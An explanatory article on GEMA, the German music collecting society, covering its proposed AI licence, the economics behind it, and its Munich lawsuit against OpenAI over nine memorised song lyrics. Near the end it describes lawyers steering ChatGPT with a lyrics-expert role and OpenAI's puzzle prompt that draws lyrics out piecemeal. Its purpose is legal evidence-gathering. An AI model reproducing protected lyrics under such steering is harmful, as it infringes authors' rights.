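# GEMA's campaign to license generative AI and its lawsuit against OpenAI over song lyrics

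## What is GEMA, and what rights does it hold over song lyrics?

GEMA is the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It licenses the works of many rightsholders together and distributes the fees to them. Its usual customers are concert promoters, broadcasters, bars and streaming services, but since 2024 it has also been trying to license works to the makers of generative AI. It published a licence model for them in September 2024. That November it sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over the lyrics of nine German songs, and in January 2025 it sued the AI music company Suno. It largely won both cases at first instance in Munich, on 11 November 2025 and 31 July 2026.

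Copyright in a song does not depend on GEMA. As GEMA's *Full effort for creators* points out, a bar would owe money for the music it plays even if no collecting society existed. But without one, the bar's owner would first have to find and negotiate with every author. GEMA replaces those negotiations with one, which it can only do if authors hand over their rights in advance and in bulk.

### One song, from author to royalty

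The OpenAI case concerns nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's words for the German pop song "Atemlos". The lyricists and their publishers already had mandate agreements with GEMA, according to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). A mandate agreement (Berechtigungsvertrag) is the standard contract by which authors and publishers entrust rights to GEMA. Under this contract, the publisher registers the song for both itself and the author, giving the title and the names of everyone who has a share in it.

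A streaming service that wants to offer "Atemlos" gets a licence from GEMA rather than from the songwriter, Kristina Bach. The licence covers GEMA's repertoire, which is all the works whose rights it administers. According to GEMA's *Your member journey*, either the service reports what people have played or GEMA identifies it. GEMA then deducts its administration costs and a contribution to social and cultural purposes, and divides the rest among composers, lyricists and publishers under its distribution plan, a set of rules that its members vote on.

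GEMA keeps a commission from the fees it collects, and the rate depends on the type of use. For streaming and downloads, GEMA's *Significantly higher royalties for music creators* announced a cut in the commission from 10 to 9 percent in January 2026, with a target of 7 percent for 2027.

If somebody streams the song in Paris, a French sister society collects the royalties and passes them to GEMA. GEMA does the same for French authors whose songs are played in Germany. The societies make these payments under contracts called representation agreements. The singer and the producer of the recording are paid through a separate society for performers and producers, GVL (2026).

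GEMA had 103,094 members at the end of 2025, according to its *Growth and economic stability*. By November 2026, the counter on its homepage, *For all who love music*, showed 108,105 members and 35.78 million works. GEMA represents over two million rightsholders worldwide, counting authors and publishers represented through foreign societies.

GEMA's income in 2025 was €1.34 billion, of which €1.15 billion was available for distribution. Online use brought in €327.9 million, just under a quarter of the total, and nearly all of that came from streaming, according to GEMA's annual figures. Live and background music still brought in more, at €530 million.

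### What the law obliges GEMA to do

The German Collecting Societies Act (VGG), available in English as the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016), requires collecting societies such as GEMA to grant rights of use to anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. Those terms must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must provide for appropriate payment. A novelist can refuse someone a licence simply out of dislike, but GEMA in principle cannot. If an AI company asks for rights that GEMA manages, any disagreement should therefore be about price and conditions.

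The Act also requires both sides to negotiate in good faith. Once GEMA has the information it needs, it must make an offer without delay or give reasons for not making one. If they cannot agree on the amount, the user can pay the part it accepts and either pay the rest under reserve or deposit it. The law then treats the rights as granted, so the user can start using the works before the price is settled.

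GEMA must set tariffs for the rights it manages and publish them, including any discounts, on its website. A tariff is normally based on the financial benefit that the user draws from the works, and it must take reasonable account of how large a part the works play in the whole use. These rules are the legal background to the 30 percent share in GEMA's licence model for AI. The part played by the works is harder to determine for a chatbot that also writes code and answers tax questions, and only occasionally reproduces lyrics, than for a music streaming service.

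A collecting society that gives certain terms to one provider of a new type of online service does not have to give the same terms to the next provider of a similar service. But a service counts as new only for its first three years in the European Economic Area. Even if this rule covers chatbots, ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and no longer counts as new.

GEMA also has duties to its members. It must manage rights within its field of activity for any rightsholder who asks, unless it has objective reasons to refuse. It may spend licence income, except money whose owner it cannot trace, only on payouts, its costs, and cultural and social purposes. It must normally pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money.

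### The rights in a lyric

German law treats a song with words as two works. The German Copyright Act (Federal Ministry of Justice, *Act on Copyright and Related Rights*, 1965) lists literary and musical works separately, and lyrics count as literary works. LG München I had no doubt that all nine lyrics in the case qualified as protected works. Lyrics are therefore protected even when a chatbot prints them without the music.

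The dispute is mostly about two of the author's exclusive rights. The reproduction right, in section 16 of the Act, is the right to make copies, temporary or permanent, by any process and in any number. The making-available right, in section 19a, is the right to offer a work to the public so that people can access it where and when they choose. Saving a lyric on a web server makes a copy, and opening the page to visitors makes the lyric available. Radio is covered by a separate section on broadcasting, not by section 19a, because the station chooses when a work is played.

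Under GEMA's *Berechtigungsvertrag* (2025), the version of the mandate agreement that members adopted in May 2025, members grant GEMA, as their trustee, exclusive rights in music with and without words. The grant covers all countries and includes songs they have yet to write. Members can withhold whole countries or types of use, but not individual songs. GEMA may sue over these rights in its own name, so an author does not have to sue an AI company personally.

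GEMA's contract with its members gives it only some of the rights in song lyrics. It receives the rights to have the words sung in public with the music, to record them and copy the recordings, and to make them available online. It generally does not receive the "graphic" rights, which cover the written or printed image of notes and words. For example, another society, VG Musikedition, licenses photocopies of lyrics for music lessons, and GEMA only handles the contracts on its behalf. The exception is online use, where the contract also gives GEMA rights in the written text, as a separate type of use that members can withhold.

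None of these clauses mentions AI training. They cover "music with words", and a defendant could well question whether that includes words without music in a language model. As a precaution, GEMA signed special agreements for the nine lyrics with the lyricists and publishers in late 2024.

### The text and data mining exception

Section 44b of the Copyright Act limits authors' exclusive rights in a way that matters a great deal to AI companies. It allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, which it defines as the automated analysis of digital works to gather information, "in particular regarding patterns, trends and correlations". The rule implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive and came into German law with the 2021 reform, the subject of Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EU DSM Copyright Directive Implementation in Germany 2021 Part I* (2023).

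The person doing the mining must have lawful access to the work and must delete the copies once the mining no longer requires them. The section permits only copying, not offering the works to the public, and it does not provide for any payment to the author.

A rightsholder can take works out of the text and data mining exception by declaring a reservation of use, often called an opt-out. Anyone who wants to mine those works after that needs permission, and the rightsholder can charge for it. Without a reservation, a collecting society has nothing to license where the exception applies. The mandate agreement therefore gives GEMA the power to declare the reservation for its members.

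For works available online, the reservation takes effect only if it is machine-readable. This is awkward for music because a lyric appears on many websites, and GEMA runs hardly any of them. GEMA's *Text and data mining* therefore states that broadcasters and online services with a GEMA licence must also declare the reservation in machine-readable form wherever they offer its works.

Website operators commonly use a file called robots.txt to bar crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. In the lawsuit, OpenAI called robots.txt the accepted market standard. GEMA objected that the file can block directories and web addresses but not a particular work, which is a fair point if the same song appears on hundreds of pages belonging to other people.

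All of this assumes that training a generative model counts as text and data mining. GEMA itself describes that question as not conclusively settled.

### How a language model comes to hold a lyric

LG München I explained how a language model is trained before it turned to the law. Training begins with a large amount of text, much of it from public websites. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each distinct token a fixed number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine how it processes its input, until they capture what the tokens mean and how closely the tokens relate to one another. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a many-dimensional space. Developers later train the model on selected prompts paired with ideal answers, and human reviewers compare its responses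 for qualities such as clarity and politeness.

When a user types a prompt, the model also breaks it into tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is. In GEMA's example, "wet" is more probable than "dry" after "Water is". The system selects a token, appends it, and runs the whole sequence through the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At zero, the system always selects the most probable token. At higher values, it sometimes selects less probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different output, meaning the reply shown to the user.

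Models sometimes reproduce stretches of their training text, partly word for word, even though this procedure doesn't look up stored pages. The cause is memorisation, which means that a model's parameters retain training material in a way that allows it to be produced again. According to the court, a sequence of tokens becomes statistically plausible enough to reappear if the training data contained it in an especially stable form or many times, for instance because many websites carried it. In the research the court cites, repetition is also a suspected cause, and the effect appears especially in large models.

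Popular lyrics fit that description closely because lyric sites and fan pages copy the same words in the same order, and the chorus repeats several times within the song.

Researchers can detect memorised text without access to the training data. They use perplexity and entropy to measure how certain the model is about each next token, and this certainty is high on memorised passages. Stopping a model from generating such passages is harder, and when the court ruled in November 2025, researchers had found no method that works for every kind of prompt.

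Both sides in the OpenAI case agreed that the nine lyrics were in the training data, so nobody needed a statistical test to show it. They disputed whether a lyric that a model can reproduce is legally a copy.

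## What does GEMA want AI companies to pay?

If a lyric inside an AI model is legally a copy, the company running the model needs permission, and GEMA has set a price for that permission. It presented its licence model on 19 September 2024 at the Reeperbahn music festival in Hamburg. According to GEMA's *AI and music* (2024), no other collecting society had developed a licence model for AI.

The licence has two parts. AI companies would pay 30 percent of what their generative services earn. Anyone who then makes money with AI-generated music, such as a streaming platform or a hotel that plays it, would also pay.

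### Thirty percent of net income

The first part covers training, which includes both pre-training on a very large body of data and later fine-tuning on a smaller selection, regardless of the format in which the company used the works. GEMA's *Two components* sets the price at 30 percent of all net income from the provider's generative model or system, including subscription fees and any other revenue from output on the provider's platform.

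GEMA almost certainly uses "net income" to mean revenue after deductions such as VAT, rather than profit, the term's usual meaning in company accounts. It gives subscription fees as its example, and it called for a share in AI providers' "revenues" in the headline of its launch announcement.

Suppose a music generator had €10 million of net income from German subscribers in a year. It would owe €3 million, even if its computing bills and salaries came to €12 million and it made a loss. If "net income" meant profit, it would owe only a minimum royalty in that case.

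GEMA wants services that earn little or nothing to pay that minimum royalty, which would rise with the amount of output they produce. Otherwise, a company could give its generator away to win users and pay authors nothing. GEMA says such minimums are common practice, but it doesn't state an amount in its description of the licence.

The licence applies to every provider of generative AI services in the German market, wherever it trained its model. Copyright is territorial, and a company that copies songs onto American servers will argue that American law applies. A fee on training would therefore fall mostly on companies that train in Germany. GEMA avoids this by linking the fee to output, which it justifies with research suggesting that training data remains embedded in trained models. That research best supports GEMA's case for works that a model has memorised, and it doesn't show that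 every song in the training data remains in the model.

GEMA also does not say whether the 30 percent applies only to income from German customers. It probably has to, because if four national societies each asked for 30 percent of the same worldwide income, they would be asking for 120 percent of it in total. A generator trained on the world's music may also need rights that GEMA does not hold, and GEMA does not explain whether it would lower its percentage to account for them.

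Tools that analyse or transcribe music without generating any are a separate business, for which GEMA offers a training dataset called PLAI.

### The charge on later uses

The second part of the licence gives authors a share of the money that generated songs earn outside the site that produced them, for example on streaming platforms or in shops. GEMA wants this share to be at least as high as for a purely human work. A hotel that replaced its usual background music with AI music would then save nothing on GEMA fees, so the share protects GEMA's existing income at least as much as it creates new income.

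GEMA also says the second part would benefit the people who pay it, because they could use AI music without worrying about infringement. In a 2026 podcast interview, ZEVEDI's *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, GEMA's general counsel Kai Welp said that while the generators are unlicensed, users cannot know whether a song they have generated infringes somebody's rights, and they carry the risk.

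According to Welp, more and more of GEMA's customers say that they play only AI music. When customers deny using its repertoire, GEMA can rely on the long-standing "GEMA presumption", under which German courts presume that the music somebody uses is protected and that GEMA represents it. In *KI-Nutzungen am Beispiel von Audio*, slides for a Munich symposium, Welp (2026) argues that the presumption should extend to AI-generated music. A customer such as a hotel would then bear the burden of proof. But a hotel that could prove that all its tracks were AI-generated could still question why it should pay GEMA.

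GEMA has not explained how the second part of its licence would deal with songs that a person and AI make together. According to Welp's slides, GEMA registers such a song entirely in the name of its human author and makes no deduction for the AI-generated part. A member who finishes a song with Suno's help can therefore collect the full author's royalty, while the authors whose songs trained Suno get nothing extra from it.

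GEMA would also have to divide the money without knowing whose works contributed to a given output, because no technical method can currently measure this. Welp isn't worried about that. He told ZEVEDI that GEMA doesn't write down what a bar plays and nobody checks what people copy at home, yet GEMA distributes the fees for both using indicators of what people listen to. Less-known authors would get a share too. This is a reasonable way to divide the money, although a song's popularity is only a rough guide to how much it contributed to an AI model.

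### Why GEMA rejects a lump sum

GEMA considers a buyout, a single payment for training data, far too little given what AI services could earn, though an AI company would probably prefer one. Welp argues that a generator can produce songs only because somebody first used original works, so their authors should share in the income from the output and its later use. He asked listeners to imagine a Spotify on which people heard only AI music. With only a one-off payment, the authors would earn nothing from that service.

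GEMA set out the principles behind this in its AI Charter, which it published after launching the licence model and before suing OpenAI. The third of the ten principles is fair participation in value creation, under which GEMA wants payment to depend on where a company offers its tool and to take account of competition with human works. It wants the same terms to apply to models trained on synthetic data, meaning material generated by another AI system. Otherwise, a company could train on songs from someone else's generator and claim that it had never used songs written by humans.

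Other principles are that AI companies should disclose their training content, ask collecting societies for licences and not shift responsibility for infringing output to their users. The principles are not binding, as heise online's *GEMA's AI charter* pointed out. GEMA describes the charter as thought-provoking and a set of guidelines.

A better argument for ongoing payments is that some companies have agreed to them. According to Welp, American licence deals for AI music include payments for training, for generating output and for later uses of that output. The first part of GEMA's proposal combines the first two. But Welp also describes these deals as "walled gardens", in which users are not supposed to take generated songs off the platform, so there are few later uses to charge for.

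### The Goldmedia study

GEMA's economic case relies mainly on *AI and Music*, a January 2024 study that predicts rightsholders will lose money. GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, commissioned it from the consultancy Goldmedia, and their chief executives wrote the foreword. Their stake in the result doesn't make the study wrong, but it is a good reason to look at how Goldmedia arrived at its numbers.

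Goldmedia reviewed existing data, interviewed 16 experts and surveyed members of the two societies online in October and November 2023. It received 15,073 replies, 5,696 of them from GEMA members. Of those who answered, 35 percent had used AI in their work, 71 percent feared that music creators might no longer be able to make a living, and 90 percent wanted payment when AI systems used their works. Only 5.2 percent of the roughly 290,000 members replied, and those worried about AI were probably more likely to reply. Even a representative survey of members' wishes and fears would not establish what a licence is worth.

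GEMA quotes a Goldmedia forecast that the market for generative AI in music will grow from about $300 million in 2023 to $3.1 billion in 2028. Goldmedia took the 2023 figure from the market research firm Market.us and the growth rate, about 60 percent a year, from another firm, S&P Global Market Intelligence. Market.us expected the market to grow by 28.6 percent a year and reach $2.6 billion in 2032. At that rate, it would reach about $1.1 billion in 2028, roughly a third of Goldmedia's forecast.

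For the loss forecast, Goldmedia first projected what authors and publishers in Germany and France would earn without generative AI, assuming that their income kept growing at its average rate from 2017 to 2022. It then used the interviews, other research and the societies' data to estimate how much of each type of income AI music would replace by 2028. It considered production music for television and social media, and background music in shops and restaurants, to be most at risk. It estimated that up to 27 percent of income, or €950 million, would be at risk in 2028, and €2.7 billion in total from 2023 to 2028.

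These percentages are expert judgement, not measured losses. An international study for CISAC, the umbrella organisation of authors' societies, produced a similar figure, 24 percent, but it also comes from the rightsholders' side. GEMA has since become somewhat less cautious. The earlier wording was "up to 27 percent at risk", but *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), GEMA's statement to the German parliament, predicts that AI competition "will" bring losses of 24 to 27 percent.

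GEMA's own income has so far continued to rise, from €1.28 billion in 2023 to €1.33 billion in 2024, according to its *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2025), and it rose slightly again in 2025. This neither confirms nor refutes Goldmedia's forecast, which compared 2028 with a world without generative AI.

If the forecasts are about right, the 30 percent alone would fall well short of authors' losses. Thirty percent of Goldmedia's $3.1 billion is $930 million for authors worldwide, while Goldmedia estimates losses of €950 million in just two countries. CISAC forecasts that AI music services will earn €4 billion in 2028, of which 30 percent is €1.2 billion, and that authors will lose €4 billion. It values the generated music itself at €16 billion, four times the services' revenue. GEMA wants the second part of the licence because most of the money would be in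 the later uses.

### What would a chatbot owe?

Unlike a music generator, a chatbot doesn't earn all its money from music, so its licence fee depends almost entirely on which income is counted. The table shows a hypothetical chatbot with €1 billion of net income from Germany.

| Income that counts | Amount | 30 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | €1 billion | €300 million |
| Music-related part, if 1 percent of use concerns music | €10 million | €3 million |
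| Music-related part, if 0.1 percent of use concerns music | €1 million | €300,000 |

The first figure is more than the €288.5 million GEMA collected from all music streaming in 2024, while the last would barely cover the cost of the negotiations.

GEMA asks for a share of "all net income" from the model or system, which supports the first row. The Collecting Societies Act supports the other two, because of its rule on how large a part the works play. GEMA could object that counting prompts about music underrates its members' contribution, since lyrics also help a model learn rhyme and idiom that it uses elsewhere. But novels and newspapers do this too. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the same parliamentary committee, de la Durantaye (2026), a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, notes that training generative AI requires a great deal of copyrighted data. GEMA can't reasonably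 claim 30 percent of a chatbot's whole income if the owners of all the other data have equally good claims to it.

It is unclear whether GEMA designed the licence for chatbots. The licence's description mentions musical works, AI songs and AI music tools, but not lyrics as a separate category. Still, the first part is addressed to "all providers of generative AI services" in Germany and covers musical works in any format, which is broad enough to include lyrics in a text model. Welp also told ZEVEDI that anyone who makes lyrics available online needs a licence, as Spotify does. The second part applies only to AI-generated music, so the licence model sets no fee for printing a chatbot's poem on a greeting card, for example.

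A chatbot provider could probably get a licence for lyrics under the first part, but the two sides would have to negotiate the price almost from scratch. GEMA has special agreements covering the nine lyrics in the lawsuit, and it would also have to show that it holds the necessary rights for any others.

### Is 30 percent too high?

Music streaming services typically pay authors and publishers together about 15 percent of their revenue. GEMA is asking AI companies for roughly twice that share.

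GEMA justifies the higher rate by calling generative AI the most intensive way to use a musical work. A streaming service sells access to songs, and their authors normally earn more when it succeeds, whereas a generator uses songs to make new ones that compete with them. But a streaming service delivers the complete song every time, while most of a generator's output is not an existing song. It is therefore debatable whether generators use songs more intensively, and competition is the better argument for a high rate.

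The provider of a music generator may also have to pay record labels and performers if it trained the generator on their recordings. In streaming, the recording side gets somewhat more than half of the revenue, over three times as much as the authors' side. If labels and performers insisted on the same ratio in AI, a 30 percent share for authors would imply more than 100 percent for recordings. GEMA's rate can therefore work only if authors get a much larger share relative to labels than in streaming. If both sides got 30 percent, the provider would keep 40 percent, a little more than a streaming service usually keeps.

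Music publishers are interested in this question. In September 2026, two of their organisations, IMPEL and IMPF, issued joint guidelines on licensing music to generative AI. Schlinger (2026) reported in *IMPEL und IMPF machen sich für Gleichberechtigung bei KI-Vergütung stark* that they were calling for equal treatment in AI payments. This difficulty does not arise for lyrics in a text chatbot, because the chatbot needs no recordings.

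### Paying twice, and paying for songs that copy nothing

GEMA wants the generator's provider to pay 30 percent of its subscription income, and the streaming platform to pay again when a generated song appears there. An AI company might object that this charges twice for the same song. GEMA's answer is that two businesses are earning money at two different points. With ordinary music, too, a record label pays to copy a song onto CDs, and a radio station pays separately to broadcast it. This is a good answer as long as the generated song on the streaming platform still contains the protected one.

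Copyright protects particular works, so a new song in a familiar style does not normally infringe anything. Welp himself said that output must be very similar to the original to count as an infringement. This doesn't affect the first part of the licence, which charges for using works in training, whatever the output. The second part is harder to justify, because current copyright law gives GEMA no obvious right to charge a hotel for playing a generated song that contains nothing protected from anyone else's work.

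One of GEMA's two replies is that AI-generated music contains protectable elements of the works used in training. It cites "latest studies" for this but doesn't name them. Some near-copies are well documented, including those in GEMA's own lawsuits, but they don't show that all output contains such elements.

GEMA's other reply, in its statement to parliament, is that authors should get a share wherever AI output replaces human works, even if nobody can prove an infringement. This is an argument about fairness, and making it binding would take a new law. The German government has now proposed that AI providers pay for generating content, whether or not existing works are recognisable in it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*).

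### A tariff or an opening offer?

A formal tariff would give GEMA's figure more weight and expose it to review. Under the Collecting Societies Act, either side can take a dispute over the use of works to the arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. If the dispute is about whether a tariff applies or is reasonable, they normally have to go to the board before a court can decide. The board proposes a settlement, which becomes binding unless one side objects in time.

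The licence model looks like a negotiating position, not a tariff. GEMA calls it a model, an approach and a framework. It has not defined "net income" or the minimum royalty, so a company could not calculate its bill. At the launch, GEMA's Christina von Gemmingen-Hornberg stressed that the society was prepared to negotiate fair terms and remuneration models. In 2025 GEMA's leadership described the lawsuits to members as a decisive step towards licence negotiations on equal terms. In February 2026 GEMA told parliament that further discussion should centre on how to design payments for later uses, which suggests that the second part of the licence is unfinished.

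GEMA offers AI licences for its repertoire, as VG WORT, the German collecting society for writers, has noted. Because GEMA must publish tariffs, it may eventually have to turn its licence model into a tariff and defend the 30 percent under the Act's criteria. It might do so reasonably well for a music generator, but it would struggle to defend 30 percent of all income from a chatbot.

An AI company that objected only to the price would not have to wait for any of this. It could ask for a licence and deposit the disputed part of the fee. But it would first have to accept that it needs a licence, and the companies GEMA sued did not. According to Welp, Suno did not answer GEMA's letters before the lawsuit and then rejected a settlement at the hearing, insisting that it needed no licence.

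## Why did GEMA sue OpenAI, and why over nine song lyrics?

GEMA could not sell licences to AI companies that thought they didn't need them. According to GEMA, many AI providers pointed to unresolved legal questions and carried on without paying. It responded with a test case, a lawsuit over a few chosen works meant to settle a question that affects many more. When GEMA (2024) announced the suit, its general counsel Kai Welp said that clarifying the law was the only way to establish a licensing model on the market.

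OpenAI was an obvious target. GEMA called it the world's leading provider of generative AI and put its annual sales at more than two billion dollars. OpenAI was also American, and GEMA complained in its *Fragen und Antworten zu den KI-Klagen gegen Suno AI und Open AI* (2025) that American providers were refusing to pay in Europe because they hoped to rely on "fair use" at home. Fair use is a US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment, and American courts were still deciding whether it covers AI training. A German judgment could establish what these companies owed in Germany, whatever the American courts decided.

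### From the opt-out to the courtroom

GEMA laid the groundwork in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when its members changed the mandate agreement so that GEMA could declare a reservation of use for their works. The change was part of a wider update after the German copyright reform. In the foreword to the meeting's agenda, GEMA's leaders discussed other parts of the update, such as new payment claims under the law on online platforms, but did not mention AI.

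GEMA has declared the reservation in the legal notice on its website since 2024. According to LG München I, GEMA introduced the matching duty for its online licensees in its 2023 tariff conditions.

OpenAI argued that the reservation was invalid because GEMA had no authority to declare it, had put it in the legal notice only in 2024, and had not made it machine-readable. OpenAI also said that it had respected robots.txt files when assembling its training data, and that all nine lyrics came from websites that either had no such file or did not use it to block the crawler of Common Crawl, a large free collection of web data. GEMA replied with screenshots that it said showed reservations on most of the sites OpenAI had named.

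The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, expected the case to depend partly on this dispute. It noted that a Hamburg court had considered a reservation in ordinary language sufficient, because AI can understand it. That view would help GEMA, but not with any lyric that OpenAI had collected before anyone reserved the rights in it. The Munich court did not have to settle these questions, because it held that the text and data mining exception did not cover the copies in the model.

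On 19 December 2023, GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company and pointed out the reservation on the website. GEMA had no AI licence to offer then. It presented its licence model the following September, and on 6 November 2024 its lawyers sent OpenAI a warning letter (Abmahnung), the usual step before a German copyright suit. The recipient can normally avoid an injunction by signing a promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it, but OpenAI did not sign one.

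GEMA's lawyers based their fee for the letter on a claim value of €600,000. That is very little for a company with billions in sales, and it suggests that GEMA cared much more about the precedent than about damages for nine lyrics.

GEMA sued in Munich one week later, on 13 November. The defendants were the Irish company that had provided ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area since December 2023 and the American company that had done so before. By then GEMA had prepared a long list of questions and answers, recruited famous supporters and scheduled an online briefing, so it had probably decided to sue well before the week was up.

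GEMA was the first collecting society to sue a generative AI provider. But Music Business Worldwide's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI, valued at $157bn, sued by GEMA in Germany* pointed out that Universal Music's publishing arm had sued the AI company Anthropic the previous autumn over lyrics in its chatbot.

In June 2025, GEMA asked the Munich court to pause the case and put questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The request is surprising from a claimant because a referral usually adds a year or more, but GEMA may have wanted an interpretation that courts in every member state would have to follow. A Hungarian case about AI was already pending before the EU court, and GEMA argued that the Hungarian court had described the technology imprecisely. The Munich judges refused, saying they had no doubts about how to interpret EU law in this case.

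GEMA also accused OpenAI of treating information about its training data as a trade secret. The court issued secrecy orders in June and September 2025, and GEMA applied to have the secrecy lifted.

The court's 42nd Civil Chamber, with Elke Schwager presiding, heard the case on 29 September 2025. Klos (2025), who covered the hearing for the legal magazine JUVE Patent, wrote that the chamber regularly hears licence claims against large internet companies. In 2024 the chamber ruled that TikTok could not use copyrighted film sequences without paying. OpenAI's lawyers, led by Marcus Grosch of Quinn Emanuel, usually litigate patents, which suited a dispute about what a model's parameters contain.

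In a statement issued the same day, *Europe’s first AI policy lawsuit*, GEMA said the proceedings had "clarified" that copyright law applies to how AI systems work. This was premature, because the court did not rule until 11 November.

### Nine lyrics by nine people

| Song | English meaning | Lyricist |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Breathless | Kristina Bach |
| "36 Grad" | 36 degrees | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer |
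| "Bochum" | A city in the Ruhr | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Männer" | Men | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Über den Wolken" | Above the clouds | Reinhard Mey |
| "Junge" | Boy | Jan Vetter |
| "Es schneit" | It's snowing | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | In the Christmas bakery | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | How lovely that you were born | Rolf Zuckowski |

GEMA has not explained why it chose these nine songs, but most people in Germany know at least some of them. Their fame helps GEMA because a language model is more likely to have memorised the words of a famous song, and because famous lyricists attract reporters. GEMA said it wanted media attention to start a public discussion about copyright and AI.

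The disadvantage is that hits are a poor sample. GEMA announced that it aimed to prove that OpenAI "systematically" uses its repertoire, but nine very popular lyrics can't prove that about the whole repertoire. In court, GEMA claimed that models memorise at least 1 percent of their training data. Even if the true figure is several times higher, an argument based on memorisation would not cover most of the training data.

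### Why a music society started with words

In its published questions and answers about the suit, GEMA said it started with lyrics because infringements of lyrics are easy to establish. If a chatbot prints the chorus of "36 Grad", anyone can compare it with the original. Whether one melody plagiarises another is more open to interpretation. GEMA wanted to avoid lengthy evidence-taking, which the other side could use to delay a decision.

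GEMA also described the case as representative of other uses, such as the generation of sound files by unlicensed services, because the legal problems are similar. This is only partly convincing. Whether a model contains a copy is a question for both text and music, but a win on exact wording doesn't establish how similar a generated tune has to be to infringe. GEMA was avoiding that question in this case but had to face it in its lawsuit against Suno.

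GEMA also argued that other internet services already pay to use lyrics. Its subsidiaries license lyrics to large music services that display them while a song plays. GEMA could therefore present ChatGPT as a competitor that wasn't paying the usual fee.

Suing over only nine lyrics had further advantages that GEMA did not mention. GEMA had to collect evidence and signatures for only nine lyricists and their publishers, and each additional song would have given OpenAI another contract to challenge. Suing over lyrics also kept performers and record labels out of the case.

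Both sides agreed that the nine lyrics were in the training data, which helped GEMA greatly. That can't fully explain why GEMA chose them, because it could not have been sure beforehand that OpenAI would concede this. GEMA first argued that ChatGPT must have trained on the lyrics because it could reproduce them without internet access.

Starting with lyrics had a drawback for composers. GEMA explains that, under rules its members adopted in 2023, income from the written text of a lyric goes entirely to the lyricist and any publisher. A composer who writes no words would get nothing from a licence for that text alone, so the lawsuit was useful to composers mainly as a precedent for music.

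GEMA said in public that training on its members' works was illegal "in any case" because of the reservation. In court, however, it challenged the copies inside the finished models and the lyrics in the output, but not the copies OpenAI made when it assembled the training data. The likely reason is the territorial limit of copyright, which also shaped GEMA's licence model. German law applied more easily to the finished models than to copying done in America, because OpenAI ran the models on servers in several European locations, including one in Germany.

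### Did GEMA have the right to sue?

OpenAI argued that GEMA had no right to sue over the lyrics. It said the mandate agreements were invalid because their terms were too unclear for a standard contract, and that GEMA had not shown an unbroken chain of rights for each lyric. This challenge was sensible, given the gaps in the mandate agreement.

GEMA was protected by special agreements it had signed with the lyricists in late 2024. The lyricists granted GEMA the exclusive right to use their lyrics, with or without sound, in AI models and in applications built on those models. The agreements expressly cover training, fine-tuning and output, as well as chatbots and AI search engines. The lyricists also assigned GEMA their claims to information and damages.

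The lyricists also gave GEMA permission to sue in its own name over distorted versions of their lyrics. GEMA needed this permission because ChatGPT often got the words wrong and still credited the real lyricist. Such a complaint concerns the author's personal rights, and a collecting society can't normally bring one without special permission.

OpenAI argued that these clauses were a blank authorisation whose extent the lyricists could not have understood. The court disagreed, because the lyricists had signed the clauses specifically for this dispute and knew what it was about. OpenAI also objected to the verb "transfer", because German law generally allows authors only to grant rights of use, not to transfer their copyright. The court considered the wording legally imprecise but harmless. GEMA's contracts have used that verb since before the Copyright Act of 1965, when authors could still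 transfer their copyright.

GEMA won the point because of the special agreements, so the court did not need to decide whether the ordinary mandate agreement would have been enough. GEMA says it would, because members also give it the rights in types of use that are still unknown when they sign. That may be correct, but an AI company could still raise the same objection over other lyrics, which is a real gap in a test case about a whole repertoire.

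### How GEMA's lawyers questioned ChatGPT

GEMA's lawyers ran the tests themselves. They asked ChatGPT in German what the lyrics of a named song were, who had written them and how the chorus went. They then asked for the first and second verses. For each lyric they submitted screenshots of one conversation and a comparison of the answers with the original. In further tests they asked for a song's guitar chords, and if ChatGPT gave only the chords, they asked for the words as well.

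The lawyers used several accounts and two versions of the product. One was the standard chatbot running on GPT-4, and the other was a group of custom agents running on GPT-4o. Paying users can set up these agents for a particular purpose. The lawyers gave theirs the role of an expert in song lyrics and added a note that the chatbot knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

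The lawyers switched off web search in the custom agents, and ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers. With search on, ChatGPT could have taken the words from a lyrics site, and its answers would not have been evidence of what the model itself contained.

ChatGPT's output differed from the original lyrics for all nine songs, but it included large parts of "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge" and two of Zuckowski's songs. For the other four, the court relied on shorter passages. ChatGPT gave the chorus of "36 Grad" word for word but followed it with an invented first verse. The matching passage from "Männer" was four lines long and contained only 15 words in German.

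OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. It said the lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and that the expert role had steered the model away from its neutral behavior. It argued that nearly all the answers were hallucinations, or invented text, and that the variation between them showed the model had not stored the lyrics.

OpenAI gave the court a prompt with 13 small puzzles to show how a user can steer a model. The puzzles included multiplying six by six and naming the German goalkeeper called Manuel who won the 2014 World Cup. ChatGPT had to solve them and join the answers into a sentence, and the result mixed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court agreed that users can provoke output in this way. But GEMA had asked only a few simple questions, and the court found that the contrast with OpenAI's example made GEMA's account more plausible.

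The court was right about that. In OpenAI's puzzle, the user already knows the lyric and enters it piece by piece. GEMA's lawyers supplied only a title, and an instruction telling a chatbot that it is an expert does not contain the lyrics of "Bochum".

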